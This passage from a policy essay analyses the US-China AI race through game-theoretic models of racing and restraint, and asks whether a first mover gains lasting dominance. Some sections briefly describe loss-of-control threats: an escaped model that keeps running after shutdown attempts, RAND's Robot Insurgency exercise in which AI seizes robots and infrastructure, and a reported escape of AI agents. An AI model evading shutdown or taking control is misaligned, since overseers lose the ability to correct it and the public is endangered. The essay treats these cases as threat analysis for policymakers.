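Resilience might even let the second country overtake the first. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that countries should judge their success by the benefits of AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. Jackson expects this harm to persist, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that some accidents, which he called *normal accidents*, are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly, because nobody can foresee every way that failures will combine. Companies are now adding AI agents to such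 systems, and in a survey Jackson cites, only one in five companies said it had a mature way of governing these agents.

Suppose AI brings any country that adopts it 100 units of benefit a year, and the leader adopts it two years before the follower. Accidents and disruption reduce that benefit by 40 units a year for the leader, but by only 20 for the better-prepared follower. The leader will be 120 units ahead when the follower starts. The follower will then close the gap by 20 units a year and catch up after six years.

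The example assumes that the leader cannot use its first two years to shut the follower out. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) examines how an early lead could instead compound into lasting dominance. The anonymous review makes a similar objection to Rideout. AI, unlike nuclear weapons, might improve itself, so a country that survived the first year of an intelligence recursion could be further behind in the second. Its power grid might withstand every cyberattack while its rival built robots and weapons far faster than it could. The faster the gap grows, the less resilience protects the country in second place.

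### Defenses that look like preparations for attack

Mueller thinks most measures that protect an AI industry threaten nobody, because strengthening a data center does not help a country invade another. That is true of the data center itself, but China might worry about what the United States planned to do inside it once it was safe from attack. The review warns that Beijing could see American hardening as preparation for a breakout, an attempt to leave rivals permanently behind. MAIM treats fortifying a project as a reason for suspicion, so a Chinese government that followed MAIM's logic might respond to Rideout with sabotage.

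Spare computing could be especially alarming to a rival. If the United States built another $500 billion worth of AI computing, Chinese analysts could not easily tell whether it was a reserve or an effort to develop AI faster. Even if the American government sincerely meant to hold the chips in reserve, it might give in to companies that wanted to use them for training.

Countermeasures against AI-enabled forces are even more ambiguous. To defend against a Chinese drone network, American engineers might look for ways to disable it, and American commanders could use the same methods to open an attack. Mueller acknowledges that the logic of protection can extend to destroying a rival's weapons before it uses them, or even before it builds them. A government that did this would be launching the kind of preventive attack that Rideout is supposed to avert.

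A government can reduce these suspicions by starting with measures that have little offensive use, such as backup power, software repairs and better ways to identify attackers. It can also explain what it is building and begin before a crisis, since defenses built just as a laboratory approaches superintelligence look much more threatening. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* suggests that rivals study AI-enabled defenses early, partly through unofficial talks between experts, so that they can adopt them quickly once the technology is ready. If both sides changed their forces together, neither would have to trust that a build-up it had never discussed was defensive.

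According to the review, Frelinger and Mueller doubt that states can tell when a rival is close to AGI, yet they expect the proposed intelligence center to notice dangerous military uses of AI in time to counter them. The two tasks differ because a new weapon usually needs testing and production, while a software breakthrough may leave little outward trace. But a cyberweapon could be as hard to detect as the model that designed it. Mistakes would usually do less harm under Rideout than under MAIM. Preparing for a weapon China never built would waste money, while wrongly detecting a recursion might start a war.

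### If control is lost altogether

Some protections against a rival would make loss of control more dangerous. If American computing were dispersed and had its own power supplies, a model could keep running after a Chinese attack, but an escaped model could also keep running after its developers tried to switch it off. The United States would therefore need a reliable way to shut down every protected site, and would have to secure that shutdown system against both Chinese hackers and the AI itself.

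AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* takes nearly the opposite approach to Rideout. It describes a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public, and deliberately leave each side able to destroy the other's computing. That vulnerability would give governments a last resort against a dangerous project, but it would also expose a valuable industry to ordinary attack.

RAND has also studied loss of control as a separate crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which was run four times with participants acting as senior American officials. In RAND's scenario, AI takes control of robots, drones, and water and power systems. Threats of retaliation would be of little use against such an AI, because it has no cities or population to protect.

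The broader resilience that Mazarr recommends would be more useful in this situation. A government might hesitate to shut down data centers or communications if hospitals, food deliveries and water depended on them. Stocks of food and medicine, backup power and manual ways of running essential services would make a shutdown less harmful, so officials could order one sooner. A shutdown could contain a system that still depended on computers the government controlled, but it would achieve much less against a superintelligence that had copied itself abroad or could defeat every military. Rideout does not slow developers' progress toward such a system, so a government worried about losing control would also have to restrain its own AI development.

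## What game the two states are playing

A government that has prepared for the worst must still decide how fast to build AI itself. The best choice depends on what its rival will do, and three recent models reach different conclusions. In a RAND model, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma if coming first is valuable enough compared with the danger, and a coordination game if it is not. In a model developed mainly at KU Leuven in Belgium, a state that is frightened enough of losing control holds back even while its rival races. In a model by the finance scholar David Tan, both states race no matter how large the catastrophe would be.

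All three models compare how much racing improves a state's chance of winning with how much danger it adds. They differ mainly in how much danger a state adds by racing when its rival is already racing.

### The RAND model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, and exactly one of them builds AGI. That country gets a payoff of *A*, and the other gets a smaller payoff, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of building AGI. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*, which is less than half.

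If either country accelerates, both suffer a loss, *c*, which represents the added risks of misuse, war and losing control of AI. They suffer this loss even if the more careful country wins.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3. If both countries hold back, each expects 60, the average of 100 and 20. A country that accelerates alone has a 70 percent chance of getting 100 and a 30 percent chance of getting 20, so it expects 76 minus *c*, a gain of 16 before subtracting *c*. In general, this gain is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), the increase in the chance of coming first multiplied by the benefit of being first rather than second.

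| What a country expects if | *c* = 10 | *c* = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 66 | 51 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 35 |
| It holds back alone | 34 | 19 |

When *c* is 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so they end up with 50 each instead of the 60 each they would get from mutual restraint. When *c* is above 16, for example 25, a country no longer gains by accelerating against a restrained rival, so mutual restraint is also an equilibrium.

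A country that holds back while its rival accelerates loses 16 in both columns. Both countries already incur *c* because of the rival's choice, so one country's restraint doesn't reduce that loss for either of them. In this model, restraint is never the best response to a rival that accelerates, however large the danger.

In the coordination game, a country's choice depends on how much it trusts its rival. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability *t*, accelerating brings an expected gain of 16 and an expected extra cost of *tc*. When *c* is 25, the country should hold back only if *t* is above 64 percent, but when *c* is 100, *t* only has to be above 16 percent. A country therefore needs less trust in its rival to hold back when the danger is greater.

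Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries make the same estimate of the danger. If American leaders put *c* at 25 but Chinese leaders put it at 10, China would accelerate whatever the United States did, and the United States would do better to accelerate too. Even a 40 percent chance that Chinese leaders thought this way would be enough to make American leaders race.

When Katzke and Futerman call the race a trust dilemma, they are in effect claiming that *c* is large, though it may not have to be enormous. If accelerating adds a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, *c* exceeds 16 once the loss from a catastrophe reaches about 107, a third more than the gap of 80 between first place and second. Most people who take human extinction seriously would accept that a catastrophe would be that bad. But a leader who thinks defeat by a rival would be nearly as bad as extinction might not, and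 would see the same race as a prisoner's dilemma.

### Repeated play and punishment

Governments can change course during a race, so Abraham and colleagues also analyze a version with many rounds. In each round there is a probability *p* that nobody builds AGI and the race continues. Until someone builds AGI, the countries earn returns from ordinary AI. A country's return per round is *h* if both hold back, *m* if both accelerate, and *f* if it accelerates alone.

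If each country must choose one pace and keep to it, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

[(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *h* − *f*.

With *c* at 10 and a 10 percent chance of AGI in each round, the left side is about 0.67, so holding back would have to earn a country at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone. That seems unlikely unless acceleration caused expensive accidents along the way, since a country with better AI can usually earn more from it.

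Restraint is easier to sustain if the countries can punish each other. Under a *grim trigger*, both hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. Neither gains by accelerating first as long as

*c* + [*p*/(1 − *p*)](*h* − *m*) > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *p*(*f* − *m*).

The left side is what a country loses by starting a permanent race, and the right side is what it gains from a one-round head start. If the interim returns are all equal, the condition is that *c* must exceed (1 − *p*) × 16. With the same numbers as before, the condition is easily met, since *c* is 10 and the right side is 1.6. Two countries that would certainly race if they chose only once can therefore hold back indefinitely, because there is only a 10 percent chance that anyone builds AGI during the cheater's head start, while the cheater faces the full danger of the race that follows.

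This result depends on the cheater losing its advantage after one round. If the rival took nine rounds to notice, the expected gain from cheating would rise from 1.6 to about 9.8. If it took ten, the gain would be 10.4 and restraint would break down. Restraint would also break down if AGI seemed close. Even with immediate detection, the threat of punishment no longer deters cheating once the chance of AGI in the next round exceeds 62.5 percent, because somebody will probably build AGI, ending the game, before the rival can punish the cheater.

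What the countries earn before AGI arrives can also favor racing. Abraham and colleagues point out that if AGI is likely to take many rounds, restraint is stable as long as *h* is larger than *m*, meaning both countries earn more by holding back together than by racing together during that time. But racing could bring both countries better products sooner. If *h* were 2, *m* were 3 and *f* were 5, the left side of the condition would fall to 1 and the right side would rise to 3.4, so the countries would race. A long wait for AGI therefore helps restraint only if the benefits of ordinary AI don't depend much on racing.

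Each round of the RAND model also starts afresh, whereas a cheater would keep what it had learned during its head start. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a lead persists and two developers can change speed at any time. The paper is about companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think its results might also apply to the United States and China.

In the model, a developer's profits grow with its own capabilities at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β. Safety research advances at speed *g*, while a developer can advance at any speed up to 1. Whenever the most advanced system is ahead of safety research, there is some risk of a disaster that would end both developers' profits. They can avoid this risk by *pacing*, which means advancing no faster than safety research.

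A developer that paces instead of racing gives up α(1 − *g*) in profit growth, but gets β(1 − *g*) back if its rival paces too. Pacing together is worthwhile if the risk from racing, suitably averaged over time, exceeds (α − β)(1 − *g*). If the rival never stops racing, pacing is worthwhile only if that risk exceeds α(1 − *g*). With α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5 the developers race, and between 0.5 and 1 either mutual racing or mutual pacing can be stable. Above 1, permanent racing is not an equilibrium, because the leader would gain by slowing down for a while.

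Each developer here sees at once when the other speeds up and can respond, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. If both prefer pacing together to racing together, the threat of a race is enough to keep them pacing. The dilemma returns when a developer can hide its progress for a time, because it can then build a lead that it keeps even after its rival starts to race. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing is stable only if the rival notices the speed-up soon enough.

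The same rivalry can be a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game, depending on whether the two states can respond to cheating in time. Two governments that mostly prefer mutual restraint will face a prisoner's dilemma if neither can, and a coordination game if both can.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that the leader keeps racing if AI capabilities are already far ahead of safety research. This happens even in the equilibrium that would otherwise support pacing, because the leader would have to stop for too long to let safety research catch up.

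### The four worlds of the Leuven model

The RAND model treats the countries as equals, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows one to be ahead. Each state either races or "pauses." A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does, where *W* is the winner's advantage. When *W* is 1, the loser gets nothing. Loss of control subtracts *C* from both states' payoffs.

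Pausing makes a project completely safe. A state that races has a safety level of *s*, which the paper sets at 0.85, so if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control. The figure is a judgment based on surveys. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

Δ is the size of the leader's lead, and σ measures how much luck affects who wins. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−Δ/σ)). If only one state races, doing so multiplies its odds of winning by *e*^*b*, where *b* = (1 − *s*)/σ. With σ at 0.1 and *s* at 0.85, *b* is 1.5 and the odds rise by a factor of about 4.5.

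For two equally capable states, this gives the following chances.

| | Safe victory | Rival's safe victory | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| A state races alone | 69.5% | 18.2% | 12.3% |
| A state pauses alone | 18.2% | 69.5% | 12.3% |
| Both race | 42.5% | 42.5% | 15% |

If the rival pauses, racing raises a state's chance of safe victory by 19.5 percentage points, but it also raises the chance of losing control by 12.3 points. If *W* is 1, racing is therefore a mistake when *C* is above about 1.6. If the rival races, pausing lowers the state's chance of safe victory by 24.3 points and the chance of losing control by only 2.7 points. With the same *W*, the state should pause only when *C* is above about 8.9.

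The paper gives general formulas for these thresholds. Let *L* be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. The state answers a pause with a pause when

*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − *e*^(−*b*)) × *L* − 1,

and it answers racing with a pause when

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (*e*^*b* − 1) × *L* − 1.

Applying both formulas to the leader and the laggard gives four thresholds, which divide the possibilities into four "worlds." In *Preemption*, both states race. *Trust* is a coordination game. In *Safe Harmony*, both states pause, and in *Subversion*, the leader pauses while the laggard races. Two equal states are in Preemption when *C* is below 1.6, in Trust when it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony when it is above 8.9.

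Subversion can arise only if one state is ahead. With a lead of 0.2, the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states made the same choice. When the laggard races, pausing lowers the leader's chance of a safe victory from 75 to 62 percent, but it also lowers the chance of losing control from 15 to under 6 percent. Pausing is therefore worthwhile for the leader if *C* is above about 1.35. The laggard has less to lose. When the leader pauses, racing raises the laggard's chance of a safe victory from 12 to 32 percent, so the laggard races unless *C* is above about 3.56. Between these two values of *C*, the leader pauses and the laggard races, even though both think loss of control would be equally bad.

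Above 3.56, the only equilibrium is for both states to pause. For two equal states, the threshold is 8.9, so an uneven race may be easier to stop than a close one.

The thresholds are sensitive to the other assumptions. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, the two thresholds for equal states fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If σ doubles to 0.2, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing does less to improve a state's odds when luck matters more. σ measures only uncertainty about who will win, since somebody always wins in the formulas, although Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

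If the chance of losing control of a racing project were 30 percent instead of 15, equal states would sustain a mutual pause once *C* passed 0.6, but a state would pause against a racing rival only if *C* exceeded about 21. The second threshold is high because, in this model, a project that takes twice the risk also gets twice the boost, which makes a reckless rival harder to beat safely.

When *W* is 1, *C* measures how much worse loss of control would be than a rival's safe victory, as a multiple of the gap between winning and losing. A leader who thinks Chinese domination would be about as bad as extinction therefore has a *C* near zero, no matter how terrible that leader thinks extinction would be.

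### Whether a paused state can still win

The paper is about a moratorium, but in its model a state that "pauses" keeps developing AI at full safety and can still build superintelligence. If both states pause, each wins half the time. A state that pauses alone still has an 18 percent chance of winning.

A state that truly stopped would have no chance of winning. If it stopped while an equal rival raced, the rival would have an 85 percent chance of a safe victory, and there would be a 15 percent chance of losing control. If both raced, the risk would still be 15 percent, but the first state's chance of a safe victory would rise from zero to 42.5 percent. No value of *C* would make stopping better, just as no value of *c* makes restraint the best response to a race in the RAND model.

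Both states could still agree to stop. If each valued the present situation halfway between victory and defeat, racing alone would have an expected value of 0.85 − 0.15*C*, compared with 0.5 for stopping together. A joint moratorium would therefore be stable if *C* were above about 2.3. But the situation would still be a coordination game at any higher *C*, because each state would race if it expected the other to.

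In the model, a frightened state therefore has a reason to develop AI carefully even if its rival does not, but much less reason to stop completely without a deal. The real case for care is probably weaker than in the model, which assumes that careful development is perfectly safe.

The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, has argued that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China." *The Selfish Moratorium*, a paper from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, has a main reply to such critics that still holds: they assume the harm from losing control of AI would be smaller than the benefit of supremacy. If that assumption is false, stopping can be in a state's own interest, provided that its rival stops too.

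### How the cost of catastrophe can cancel out

Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, most recently revised in May 2026, considers a later decision. Two states are close to having AGI, and each must choose whether to deploy it first. Deployment costs *I* and succeeds with probability π, giving the world an AGI worth *V*. The first state keeps most of that value and the second gets a share *S*. If deployment fails, each suffers a loss of *D*. The expected payoffs are

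- for the first state, (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*;
- for the second state, *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

A state prefers to go first when the first payoff is larger than the second. The term (1 − π)*D* is in both payoffs and cancels out, so the condition is that *V* is above *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)π]. A state that considered only whether deployment was worthwhile would wait until *V* was above [*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/[(1 − *S*)π].

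If *I* is 10, *S* is 0, π is 0.5 and *D* is 100, each state deploys when AGI is worth more than 20, even though deployment has a positive expected value only when AGI is worth more than 120. If AGI is worth 60, a state expects to lose 30 by deploying first and 50 if its rival deploys first. Both would prefer that nobody deployed it, because then neither would lose anything.

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region." It grows as the possible catastrophe gets worse. If *D* were 1,000, deployment would be worthwhile only above 1,020, but the states would still deploy above 20.

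The outcome is even worse when a state believes it is the safer of the two. In that case, by going first it reduces the danger to everybody, including itself. Tan calls this extra motive the *saviour premium*, and it equals *D* multiplied by the difference between the two states' chances of success. If *S* is 0, the state deploys when *V* is above

[*I* − *D*(π_self − π_rival)]/π_self.

If a state gives itself a 50 percent chance of success and its rival 45 percent, the threshold falls from 20 to 10. If it gives its rival only 40 percent, the threshold is zero, so it would deploy an AGI with no economic value to prevent the rival from deploying a more dangerous one. The more it fears catastrophe, the stronger this motive becomes. Each government can easily believe it is the safer one, although at most one of them is right.

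The harm from a catastrophe cancels out of the formula exactly only if the danger is the same whoever deploys and whenever they do it. If the rival is safer, with a 60 percent chance of success compared with the state's own 50, the threshold rises to 40 and keeps rising as *D* increases. The same happens if the two are equally careful now but the rival would use extra time to make its system safer.

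### What happens if nobody deploys

Tan assumes that if one state waits, the other will deploy, and gives this as the main difference from the RAND model. In the RAND model, the countries are deciding whether to start racing, whereas in Tan's game they are already racing and each assumes the other will accelerate.

If waiting might prevent deployment altogether, the result changes. Tan's model doesn't allow for this, but it is easy to add. Let *q* be the chance that nobody deploys if this state waits, and count that outcome as zero. With *S* at 0, waiting now brings an expected loss of (1 − *q*)(1 − π)*D*, so the state deploys only when *V* is above

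[*I* + *q*(1 − π)*D*]/π.

| Chance that nobody deploys if this state waits | Deploys above, if *D* = 100 | Deploys above, if *D* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 20 |
| 10% | 30 | 120 |
| 50% | 70 | 520 |
| 100% | 120 | 1,020 |

The top row is Tan's result. In every other row, a worse catastrophe makes a state more cautious. If the catastrophe is bad enough, even a 10 percent chance of preventing it has a large effect.

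This is nearly the same calculation as in the RAND model, where a country holds back if *tc* is above 16. In both papers, the danger affects a state's decision only to the extent that holding back might avert it, so a shared danger cannot restrain a state that is certain its rival will go ahead.

*q* seems unlikely to be zero today. There is little public evidence that Beijing is racing to superintelligence, and Chinese companies would have to make more of the advances themselves if American companies stopped making them. But *q* may be low, because even if China held back, some other project might not. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed worries about safety. Most of these projects could not get enough chips to compete at the frontier now, but more will be able to as the cost of reaching a given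 capability falls.

*q* could also fall as AGI gets closer. Before either state has a working system, both can still choose not to build one. A state that learns its rival is about to deploy may think it has only days to act, which is close to the situation Tan describes. The cancellation is therefore a reason to agree on restraint early, before each side sees the other's deployment as inevitable.

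Tan proposes to change the payoffs by sharing AGI's value between the two states. With the numbers above, giving the second state 40 percent would raise the deployment threshold from 20 to 100. Giving it about 45 percent would raise the threshold to 220, the level at which deployment is worthwhile for the two states together. But the second state would need to believe that a newly dominant rival would hand over the promised share. Promises not to exploit a lead have the same problem.

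### Why the models disagree

The table compares how much a state reduces the danger by holding back in each model.

| Model | If the rival holds back too | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Removes the whole cost of acceleration | Not at all |
| Roussel and colleagues | Removes the whole danger | Somewhat, because the careful state may still win |
| Tan | Not considered | Not at all |
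| Fudenberg and Koh | Removes the danger once both keep pace with safety research | For a time, if the leader is the one that slows down |

The models therefore give fairly similar results for mutual restraint. In the RAND model, a 15 percent risk is enough to produce a coordination game when the loss from catastrophe is about 1.3 times the gap between first and second place. In the Leuven model, the comparable threshold for equal states is 1.6. These results rest on different numbers, so their similarity is partly a coincidence, but in both models mutual restraint is possible at levels of danger that many AI researchers consider realistic.

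The larger disagreement is about how to respond to a rival that is already racing. Abraham and colleagues set the loss *c* at the same value whether one country accelerates or both do, though they mention that a second racer might increase the danger. Suppose *c* is 10 if one country accelerates and 30 if both do. A country would then get 66 by accelerating alone, 60 if both held back, 34 by holding back alone and 30 if both accelerated. This is the game of chicken, so a country would hold back if it were sure the other would accelerate. If the losses were 25 and 45 instead, both countries would hold back whatever the other did.

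How much danger a second racer adds depends on what happens after one state wins. If the first superintelligence stops anyone else from building another, only the winner's carelessness matters. If the loser can finish its own project later, each careless project adds a separate risk. Two projects with independent 15 percent risks would together have a 27.75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that made its own project safe would cut that to 15 percent, even if its rival remained reckless.

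The belief that the first to build superintelligence wins for good is the strongest reason to race, and it also makes one state's restraint look less useful. Someone who doubts it has more reason to be careful, because winning is worth less and running one's own project safely prevents more harm.

### What leaders appear to believe

The models describe how a state should act given its beliefs, so a model that fits a government afraid of losing control of AI may not apply to a confident one. Roussel and colleagues argue that this fear is growing. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that year, 61 percent of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future. Roussel and colleagues also cite President Biden's executive order on AI safety, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration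 on AI risks, and the new government institutes for AI safety.

The polls are rather weak evidence about the values in the models. They asked citizens, not the officials who would decide, and did not ask whether losing control would be worse than losing to China. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven concedes that current investment and competitive rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect racing to bring more benefit than harm.

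Tan doubts that a "warning shot," a serious but limited AI disaster, would change this. It would raise estimates of *D*, but *D* cancels out, and a state that thought it was the safer one might even speed up. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was a small test of this prediction, with mixed results. OpenAI then paused some of its training and Amodei called for a slowdown, but neither government has agreed to one. A disaster could still restrain both states if it convinced each that the other was frightened too, because that would raise *q* and *t* as well as *D*.

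### When holding back alone is rational

A state with a comfortable lead has the most to gain from being careful even if its rival is not. In the Leuven model, a leader with an 88 percent chance of winning should develop AI at full safety whenever *C* is above 1.35, even if the follower races. Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They assume that the danger comes from the most advanced system in the world, so the leader can reduce it by slowing down, at least until the follower catches up. The follower's restraint does not improve safety in their model. On this view, the United States has more reason than China to slow down first.

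A state may also hold back alone to change what its rival does. In the RAND model the countries choose at the same time, so neither can influence the other. If the United States could visibly commit to restraint first, China's response would depend on *c*. When *c* is 25, the two states are in a coordination game, and China would hold back because it would get 60 by doing so and 51 by accelerating. When *c* is 10, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and China would accelerate despite the American restraint because it would get 66.

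American leaders would not know for certain which game they were in. With *c* at 25 for the United States, holding back first yields 60 if China follows and 19 if it doesn't, compared with 35 in a mutual race. Holding back first is therefore worthwhile if China is more than 39 percent likely to follow. If the two countries choose at the same time, the United States needs to be 64 percent confident that China will hold back. It could accept even worse odds if it could resume development soon after seeing China accelerate, since it would then lose less than the full 16 (35 minus 19).

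Both calculations hold only if China sees that the United States has really held back. In both, as in the models, restraint means developing AI at a careful pace. If China did not follow, a complete halt would hurt the United States more than a careful pace would.

Sharing safety methods can benefit a state even under Tan's assumptions. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a state that finds a way to control advanced AI should share it, because other states are likely to adopt it and no state wants its rival to lose control. If American research raised from 40 to 50 percent the chance that a Chinese AGI would be safe, the expected American loss from a Chinese failure would fall from 60 to 50 when *D* is 100. That increase would also remove the saviour premium for an American government that put its own chance at 50 percent, and with it one reason to rush. Sharing can backfire if the same methods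 help China build more capable systems sooner, so the best methods to share are those that make AI safer without making it much more powerful.

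## Whether being first brings lasting dominance

How much a state gains by racing depends on how much better it is to come first than second. In the RAND model, with first place worth 100 and second place worth 20, a country gained 16 by accelerating while its rival held back. If second place were worth 80, it would gain only 4, so a much smaller danger would be enough to deter it from accelerating.

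All six options depend on whether being first brings lasting dominance. If the loser could catch up a year or two later, the leader would have less reason to hurry and the follower less reason to sabotage the leader's project. A leader that paused would lose some of its advantage but not its independence. The leader would be less tempted to break a promise not to exploit its lead, and a state could survive being cheated in a deal. Preparing to withstand a rival's AI would also be more useful, since such preparation does little against a rival that can overcome any defense.

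A large early lead may not last. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. Some people think superintelligence would be different because whoever builds it first could stop anyone else from building it.

### The argument for dominance

The argument has three steps.

1. The leading state automates AI research slightly before its rival, and its small lead grows into a large one.
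2. It uses its better AI to develop weapons and defenses that the rival cannot match.
3. These prevent the rival from retaliating with nuclear weapons, so the leader can threaten it safely.

Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, lists four things that believers in lasting dominance expect AGI to provide: attacks that no other state can stop, defenses against even a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and ways to manipulate a rival's political system. If the leader cannot keep its lead, the follower will soon have similar capabilities. If the leader keeps its lead but cannot neutralize its rival's nuclear weapons, it may be far richer and stronger, but the rival can still destroy its cities.

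### How far ahead the United States is

The American lead has averaged seven months, but Epoch AI found that it ranged from four to 14 months between 2023 and 2025. More recent estimates differ even more, largely because they measure different things.

CAISI gives each AI model an ability score, *θ*, and each task a difficulty, *δ*, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−(*θ* − *δ*))). On its published scale, a 200-point lead triples the odds of success. In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had roughly 12 times the odds of solving a given task. On a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's model was eight months behind because it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the tests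 that DeepSeek had chosen to report, its model seemed only two months behind.

The same two models can seem close or far apart depending on the test. They scored 99 and 96 percent on one mathematics contest, but 78 and 44 on a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language. An easy test makes the gap look small because both models get nearly everything right, and developers may be able to raise their scores on a public test by preparing for it.

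Percentage gaps are therefore a poor guide to the size of the lead, though they suggest that it has shrunk. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a gap of 2.7 percent, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. China Daily cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates of 15 percent early in 2026, 9 percent in May and 3 percent after a DeepSeek release in September. The two series disagree about the spring of 2026, so they cannot be combined into a single trend.

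The gap also varies by subject. Kimi K3's win in front-end coding was based on people's preferences, and the model solved only about 39 percent of the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious level of software attack in 41 attempts, while the best American models reached it in 20 on average. Skill at hacking and at solving unfamiliar research problems is much more relevant to the argument about dominance than skill at front-end coding.

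### Whether automated research would widen the lead

A modest lag today could become a huge difference in capability, even if the follower never falls further behind in time. Suppose the United States automates its AI research seven months before China and then works ten times faster. In those seven months it makes as much progress as it would have made in 70 months at the old pace. When China then automates its own research and speeds up by the same amount, it is still seven months behind, but that lag now represents nearly six years of progress at the old pace.

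The factor of ten is doubtful because researchers also have to wait for experiments to run on a limited supply of chips. If half of their time is spent on experiments that AI cannot shorten, and AI makes the other half ten times faster, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of only 1.8 (and by at most 2, however fast AI makes that half). The American lead would then grow to about 13 months of ordinary progress instead of 70.

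As of late 2026, AI does much of the engineering in leading laboratories but not all of the research. Amodei thinks this help is the main reason progress has been faster since the summer. His view carries some weight because he can see inside a leading laboratory, though he is also arguing for new laws. Engineering is relatively easy to automate because a computer can quickly check whether code works. AI is still much weaker at inventing new methods and judging which ideas deserve an expensive experiment, where results come slowly.

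Measurements of progress give some support to both sides. Epoch AI found that the best models' scores on its capability index had risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared. That is more than double the earlier rate of six points a year. But a new training method caused the increase, and the steady rate since then gives little sign that advances in AI are speeding up further AI research.

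The best closed models may have improved faster in 2026 than their long-run trend. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed them by an average of eight points, or four months, since January. At the long-run rate of 14 points a year, the closed models would have needed seven months to gain eight points. However, a few large releases may have distorted the averages instead.

### What a follower can take from the leader

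A follower can keep the gap from growing by copying the leader. The easiest way is distillation, which requires only access to the leader's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so uneven. American companies block many requests for help with hacking, so a copier gets fewer examples to learn from. It gets none from a model that the leader uses only internally, so distillation would be least useful if the leader automated its research in secret.

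Theft could close much more of the gap, because stolen weights include abilities that customers never see. In the example above, a Chinese spy who stole the leading American model six months after automation would obtain 60 months' worth of ordinary progress at once. But China would need enough chips to run the model, and with only a tenth as many as the United States, its automated research would still be much slower. Mueller thinks Beijing might deliberately let the Americans reach AGI first, then steal what it could and try to put the technology to better use.

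Open release helps everyone who has the necessary chips. Since several of the best open-weight models are Chinese, it currently does more to help other countries catch up with China than to help China catch up with the United States. It also limits how far ahead of the rest of the world either country can get, as long as developers keep releasing their best models.

### From better AI to better weapons

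A country with far better AI than its rivals would still have to produce weapons. Fearon gives the example of an excellent drone swarm designed by AGI. Factories would have to build it, soldiers would have to learn to use it, and officials with conflicting interests would have to settle thousands of details. He suspects that the greatest military benefit would go to whichever country made its arms industry radically more efficient, which depends on politics as much as on AI. This objection is weaker if robots do most of the manufacturing, though someone would have to build the robots first.

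Hacking is an important exception because software doesn't have to be manufactured. Fearon expects that if both sides could hack each other, each would trust its own complicated operations less and so be slower to attack. But a country that could disable an enemy's communications while protecting its own might win conventional battles quickly, at least for a time. The American lead in hacking tests makes this the most plausible route to a sudden military advantage.

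Even a large conventional military advantage is of limited use against a nuclear power. Fearon compares war between countries without nuclear weapons to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win despite being weaker. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's wealth, yet they have been unable to make it give up its nuclear weapons.

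A state in the lead might still seize something that its rival valued less than survival. Fearon mentions disputed territory, and says China could use better targeting against American forces at the start of a war over Taiwan. The state that came second could therefore lose a lot and still survive.

### Whether AI could defeat nuclear retaliation

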